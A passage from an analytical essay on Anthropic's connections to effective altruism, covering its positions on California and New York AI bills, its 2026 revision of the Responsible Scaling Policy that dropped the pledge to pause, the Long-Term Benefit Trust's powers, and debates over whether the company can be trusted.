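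Elon Musk's position makes the ties look less important. He owned the rival company xAI and never joined the movement, but he publicly supported the bill, and more clearly than Anthropic did. Ties to effective altruism were therefore not necessary for supporting the bill, and Anthropic's were not enough to secure its endorsement. OpenAI opposed the bill, as one might expect of a company with weaker ties.

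In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a narrower California bill, SB 53, which became law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which changed little for Anthropic because the company already had one. Amodei was also publicly asking for less regulation by then. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that the law should require testing and audits of powerful models, but in 2025 he argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency.

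Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led the company's policy work, warned that the fines in New York's RAISE Act could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, called the warning misleading because the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models.

The Trust has no publicly known role in any of these positions. When Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August 2024, the Trust had elected only one of the company's directors.

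### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table takes the earlier rules from Williams and Freund's account and the new ones from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are too weak for a more capable model | Pause, with an exception if rivals were going ahead without similar safeguards | No automatic pause, but Anthropic must publish its assessment of the risks and its reasons for going ahead |
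| Anthropic has a clear lead with a very capable model | Same rule | Delay until there is a strong case that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All leading competitors can make a strong safety case | Same rule | Match or exceed their safety, with a delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | No specific rule | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

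Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also began publishing safety goals that it will grade itself against and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. But the strictest future requirements, such as security against hackers working for governments, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet them even if other companies don't.

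Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 and led the work on it. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relays a Time article, Amodei and the board approved it unanimously. The directors elected by the Trust therefore voted for it too. Anthropic also had to consult the trustees, but they had no veto and their advice is not public.

The new policy did give the trustees some new power. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors are already creating similar risks, the trustees and the board must both approve the report that makes this argument. Since version 3.2, adopted in April 2026, the trustees can also ask for an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs their approval.

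The approval right is an important addition to the Trust's powers because it lets the trustees object to a specific argument for going ahead without having to replace directors. But the right comes from a company policy, and the board only has to consult the trustees before changing it.

Karnofsky gave several reasons for dropping the pledge. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be secure against government hackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. He also argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead.

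Some of the pledge's defenders hoped that a pause would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky expected a pause to look like a false alarm, because a company may go through a long period when it can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot persuade others that they are dangerous. Anthropic had already faced this problem with biological weapons. Nine months after turning on its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

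Karnofsky argues that the pledge made it harder for employees to assess models honestly. They knew that if they judged a model to be over the threshold, the company might have to stop work. He does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below it. So a rule meant to make Anthropic careful could have made its safety assessments less reliable.

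Competition also explains the decision well. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Effective altruism is hardly needed to explain this conclusion if DeepMind's leader reached it too.

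Karnofsky had spent a year working on the revision of Anthropic's safety pledge, so the Defense Department's threats during its dispute with the company could at most explain the revision's timing. The two events coincided, and the headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects them.

The person who led the revision came from the effective altruism movement, which complicates the usual story of effective altruists restraining a company that would otherwise race ahead. He compared the likely results of keeping the pledge with those of dropping it, a way of arguing that many effective altruists would recognise. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". This will not reassure people who valued the pledge because it would bind Anthropic even when keeping it looked unwise.

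Reactions were mixed even among people worried about AI. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, thought Anthropic now believed it had to go into "triage mode" because ways of managing the risks were not keeping up with the models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to break the commitments openly than silently later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, but they also came to prefer candour to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They fear other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

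They also make the best criticism of the revision, which is that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for laws that bind everyone. SB 1047 would have applied to Anthropic's main American competitors too, and Anthropic spent much of 2024 trying to narrow it.

### Can Anthropic be trusted?

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes, and asked employees whether their leaders would keep a promise if doing so meant falling behind in the AI race. About three months later, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, partly to avoid falling behind.

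The author's strongest point was that Anthropic's changes consistently moved towards fewer restrictions and less support for regulation, which fits a company responding to commercial pressure. If its leaders were simply learning, one would expect some revisions to make the company stricter and others to make it looser.

This test is fair but not decisive, because Anthropic began with ambitious commitments about technology that did not yet exist, and a company that starts with strict rules will mostly loosen them when it makes corrections. Some later changes tightened the rules, such as the trustees' new powers over outside reviews. The timing of some changes is harder to excuse, especially the one that exempted insiders about a week before the rule took effect.

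The essay also described severance agreements that barred some departing employees from criticising Anthropic or revealing that they had agreed not to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disclosed this in July 2024, two months after a similar scandal at OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had recently begun removing the terms and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee now at Google DeepMind, said his agreement had explicitly forbidden him from mentioning it.

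The 2026 policy bars agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns, and lets them disclose any such clause. In this case, the company put a safeguard in writing after someone from the surrounding community complained, although OpenAI's scandal might have led it to do so anyway.

In reply to the essay and related criticism, one person argued that Anthropic employs too many people who had quit OpenAI in protest for its leaders to keep up a deception for long. Another thought the Trust already provided meaningful oversight, because Anthropic consulted it on policy changes and sent it safety reports before releasing models. An OpenAI employee denied that either company was untrustworthy, arguing that leaders in a fast-changing field should change their minds. The essay's author answered that a system with many well-meaning parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole.

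The point about former OpenAI employees is a good reason to doubt a deliberate plot. It is a weaker reason to doubt gradual drift, in which each revision seems reasonable to sincere people. The essay also relied heavily on anonymous sources, so readers cannot check several of its most serious claims, particularly those about private lobbying.

### The case that the ties made Anthropic more careful

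Karnofsky is the best-placed defender of the view that people who care about AI risk do more good inside a leading company than outside it. He thinks a better filter, a published risk assessment or an outside review can count as success without a dramatic rescue, because each makes disaster a little less likely and other companies may copy it. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, makes a similar claim about governance. Anthropic quoted him as saying that directors such as Kreps and Reed Hastings had strengthened it, though he named no decision they had changed.

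Karnofsky makes a good case for particular safeguards, but the ties also helped create and staff Anthropic, the company that needed those safeguards. A safer version of Claude can also still push OpenAI and Google to move faster.

### The case that they sped up the race

In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao argues that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance. Her account of the founders' earlier work supports the charge that they sped up AI development. While at OpenAI, Amodei insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. He wanted OpenAI to build larger models as quickly as possible but not release them immediately. Anthropic took much the same approach with the first Claude, but later began releasing models that it described as the best available.

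Critics also charge that the movement gives Anthropic moral cover. Engineers who would feel uneasy about building more powerful AI elsewhere can tell themselves that their work at Anthropic serves safety, and the movement's job listings and conferences make that easier to believe. Two critics of the company, Joe Collman and Joe Rogero, wrote with a co-author that Anthropic had never published an estimate comparing the risk it causes with the risk it removes. Any such estimate would be very uncertain, but a company that justifies itself by its overall effect on risk should be willing to show its reasoning. Anthropic's new risk reports are supposed to explain why the benefits of its models justify their dangers.

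Hao's evidence also limits how much of the acceleration one can blame on ties to effective altruism, because Amodei had the talent and determination to build larger models before anyone in the movement invested in Anthropic.

### The case that the movement has too much influence on policy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that unelected donors were helping to choose lawmakers' advisers, who might favour distant catastrophes over harms AI was already causing. Other foundations also pay for fellowships in Congress, and each office decides whom to accept, but few foundations have put so much money into a field with so few other experts.

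In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to benefit the company they are supposed to restrain. He said Anthropic was spreading fear to get state laws that would hurt startups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that many startups are Anthropic's customers, and that Anthropic would prefer a single national standard.

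The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, but not to the milder charge that Anthropic favours rules that burden it little because it already follows them. Anthropic says it had hoped its policy would lead to companies being required to publish safety frameworks.

Sacks thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, while the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it had fought the regulation that mattered. Both could be partly right, because Anthropic wants every developer to meet roughly the standard it has already set for itself. But if the movement had controlled Anthropic's lobbying, as the most suspicious accounts imply, the company would probably have endorsed SB 1047.
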